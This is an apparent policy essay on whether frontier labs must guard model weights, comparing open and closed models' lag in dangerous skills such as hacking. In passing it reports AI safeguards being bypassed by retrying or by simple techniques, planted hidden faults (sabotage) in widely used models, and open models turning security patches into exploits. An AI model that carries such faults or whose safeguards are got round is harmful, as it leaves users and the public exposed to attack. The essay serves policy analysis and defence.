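Models that look comparable on average can differ widely in a dangerous skill. When Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July 2026, it was only 95 days behind the closed models on the general index that Raschka uses. But it had failed every Chrome task in the British and American tests, so someone who stole one of the models that could do many of them would have gained a skill that K3 lacked. Critics of guarding weights can accept this and ask only that companies compare models skill by skill, and stop guarding any model that trails open ones in every dangerous skill. That is also the better reading of the exemption, so these differences in skill limit the argument that guarding weights is futile but don't defeat it.

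A laboratory's servers also hold versions of its models that were never trained to refuse, but the critics reasonably reply that criminals can already get such a model without stealing it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was set. AISI got past the occasional refusals of another open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, just by trying again.

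When a stolen model is more capable than the open ones, though, its missing safeguards matter a good deal. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. The study comes from Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so the contrast calls for some caution. But it explains why stealing a leading model can be dangerous even when anyone can pay to use it, since a thief, unlike a paying customer, doesn't have to get past the provider's filters.

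A break-in may also expose training code and data that could help a rival or a hostile state build its next model. The critics can fairly call that mainly a commercial loss, which the company has strong reason to prevent without a legal duty. Their argument is weaker for sabotage. If an intruder plants a hidden fault in a model that a thousand companies use, the existence of a better model elsewhere doesn't make those companies safer. The reasoning behind the exemption therefore applies only to theft and leaks, yet the exemption removes all of Commitment 6, including the check of training data for signs of tampering. A provider would still want to protect its customers, and its other commitments still require the risks to be acceptable.

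A last reason to guard weights is that it gives defenders time to prepare. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, through Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who estimate that similarly capable models reached everyone else about five months after the announcement. AISI likewise describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. Z.ai also seems to have seen some value in delay, since it publicly gave safety reasons for holding back weights. ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had done so.

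The critics' best answer is that finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Even a fix can help attackers until users receive it. Firefox's developers, for example, publish the code for a security fix before users get the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each, and that a victim had to click only once. A five-month head start is worth much less if updates are slow to reach users. It is also worth less if the company doesn't share its model with any defenders, although keeping the model from attackers still has some value.

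By the end of October, Lambert still largely stood by the earlier post but was nervous about it. A wave of critical vulnerabilities, including some in GitLab, had led people to call the month "Black October", and Lambert no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive change that the whole software industry would have to make. Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox flaws, for example, a criminal would have to set up a website and get people to visit it.

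Black October doesn't settle the argument, because the attackers may have used open models, closed ones or none at all. But it makes it harder to cite a quiet month as evidence that a leak would do little harm. The critics are right that theft matters little when a model trails an open one in every dangerous skill. For a leading model, a few months' protection can be valuable, and how valuable depends partly on how long open models take to catch up.

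### How far open models are behind

Raschka measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, using an Artificial Analysis index that puts older and newer models on one scale. The lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high as the open model to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. Kimi still led the open models on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

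The lag therefore grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops. Other flagship models in Raschka's comparison were 71 days (Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 175 days (Amazon's Ergo) behind when their weights came out.

In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimate it at six to seven months, using an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores behind that estimate. GLM-5.3, then the best open model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 157 and GPT-5.5 at 162. The best closed models had reached 171. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March and GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 7.4 and 5.8 months before Lee and Barry published their result on 16 October. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores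 rest on only a few tests.

The estimates of three months and of six or seven months probably differ partly because they measure different skills. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in early 2026. Its *Open-weight models* page also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, so open models are further behind than their general scores suggest in at least one skill besides hacking.

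The two figures also come from different dates and different models. Raschka's 64 days end when Kimi's weights came out, whereas Lee and Barry's six to seven months run to mid-October, some weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. Lee and Barry also published before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were released in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later found Kimi roughly level with a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, which suggests a lag of about five months at Kimi's release.

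The gap also depends on the kind of test. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on the simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests than short ones. A model that gets stuck halfway may also be bad at long plans in general rather than at hacking.

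*How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Developers may be training on material that resembles the public questions, deliberately or not. If so, a company that relied on public benchmarks to claim the exemption would overrate the open model.

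Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which makes the case for open models, estimates that they lag closed models by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task a model can complete.

| Measured by | What the test covers | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Best models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
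| Mozilla | Length of task | Best models | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | Best models | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | Best models | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Long network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

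Predicting the lag is harder than measuring it. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* predicted that open models would draw level on that date, but Raschka's measure still put the lag at 93 days that day. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months by mid-2026, but its test of Kimi suggests that the lag has roughly held since then.

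### How long a closed model stays covered

A three-month lag doesn't mean that Commitment 6 covers a new closed model for only three months. Raschka's method compares the open model with a closed model that scored at least as high, and that closed model is not "inferior" to the open one. So on this index, Fable 5.1 was still covered on 3 December, 93 days after its release.

Kimi did overtake the earlier Claude Fable 5, which Raschka's dates imply was released to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 must have scored below 337, or it would have been the first closed model to reach that level. Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, 148 days after 9 June. Unless another open model passed it sooner, Fable 5 therefore stayed covered for almost five months on an overall comparison, more than twice as long as the 64-day lag suggests.

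If the comparison is made risk by risk, a model can stay covered for longer, because an open model has to overtake it in every serious risk. In mid-October, almost six months after its release, GPT-5.5 was still two points ahead of GLM-5.3 on the hacking index. If Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook it on 4 November, which AISI's later result makes plausible, GPT-5.5 would have been covered for 195 days. A model that kept a lead in biology would stay covered even after losing its lead in hacking.

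All of these periods start when the closed model is released to the public, but a signatory has to protect the weights before then. Suppose a company finishes pre-training on 1 January, starts selling access on 1 May, and loses its lead to an open model on 1 October. Measured from release, the lag is five months, but the company has had valuable weights to guard for nine months.

Private models also make the true lag longer than the published figures. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. If a laboratory's best internal model is three months ahead of its best commercial model, and the best open model is three months behind that commercial model, a thief who takes the internal model gains a lead of about six months over open models. The argument that guarding weights is futile is therefore weakest for internal models, whose weights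 are the most worth stealing.

The lag behind closed models hardly matters to a company that intends to publish its weights, because the exemption depends only on how its model compares with other open models.

### One release frees every weaker model

The exemption can also be criticized for the opposite reason, that it gives up too much. Özcan and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. Under Commitment 6 of the Code, that release would end the security commitment for every weaker model.

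A company needs a "safe reference model" to reduce its testing but can point to a dangerous model to justify dropping its security, because the two rules serve different purposes. When a company reduces its testing, it relies on the other model as evidence that its own is safe. For dropping security, it matters only that a thief could use the other model instead, whether or not that model has passed an assessment, since guarding weaker models wouldn't make the dangerous one less available.

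That defence works for theft, but it doesn't cover sabotage. It also doesn't cover the company's next model, which may need the controls that the company let lapse while its earlier models were exempt.

The exemption has been harder to use than this criticism suggests, because the glossary allows comparison only with systemic-risk models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-4.7 and gpt-oss-120b each took between 4.2 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, well below the 10^25 threshold, so they probably didn't count. Before larger open models such as Kimi K3 arrived in mid-2026, a signatory may have had few models to cite except older ones such as Llama 3.1 405B.

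Critics who consider guarding weights futile could fairly object to that restriction. A better rule would accept any downloadable model as a comparator, whatever its training compute, but require the company to show that its own model was weaker in each specified risk. The rule would also keep a few inexpensive protections against tampering for every model and require the company to send its comparison to the AI Office when it claims the exemption. This would address most of the criticism from both sides without requiring companies to guard models that nobody would want to steal.

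### What would settle the disagreement

How far open models lag behind closed ones is the easiest question to settle. Testers would need to run private tests for each of the Code's specified risks on the day a model's weights are released, and put equal effort into drawing out the abilities of open and closed models. AISI says its own set-up probably underestimates open models slightly, because it made no special effort to optimise them.

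General indexes are too imprecise for close cases. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158 (uncertainty range 155 to 166) and the open model Kimi K2.6 at 152 (148 to 159). The ranges overlap, but some of the error is probably common to both models, which would make their ranking more reliable than the overlap suggests.

The value of delay is harder to measure. It depends partly on how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities from Project Glasswing had been fixed, and how many of the fixes had reached users, before GLM-5.3's weights came out. If users had received fixes for most of them, the five months of protection was very useful. If most users were still running the old software, Lambert's first view seems more plausible. Investigators could also establish which models attackers used in the autumn, and whether attacks that depend on AI rise after each major open release. A rise would suggest that keeping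 such a model away from criminals for longer prevents harm.

Whether to compare models overall or skill by skill is partly a legal question, which the AI Office could answer in guidance and the Court of Justice could settle. The answer also depends on how often the two comparisons give different results. If the model that leads overall almost always leads in hacking and biology too, a general index would be good enough and easier to use. Kimi K3's failure on the Chrome tasks suggests otherwise, and developers who remove dangerous skills, as Moonshot tried to do with K3.1 Pro, will make the results differ more often.
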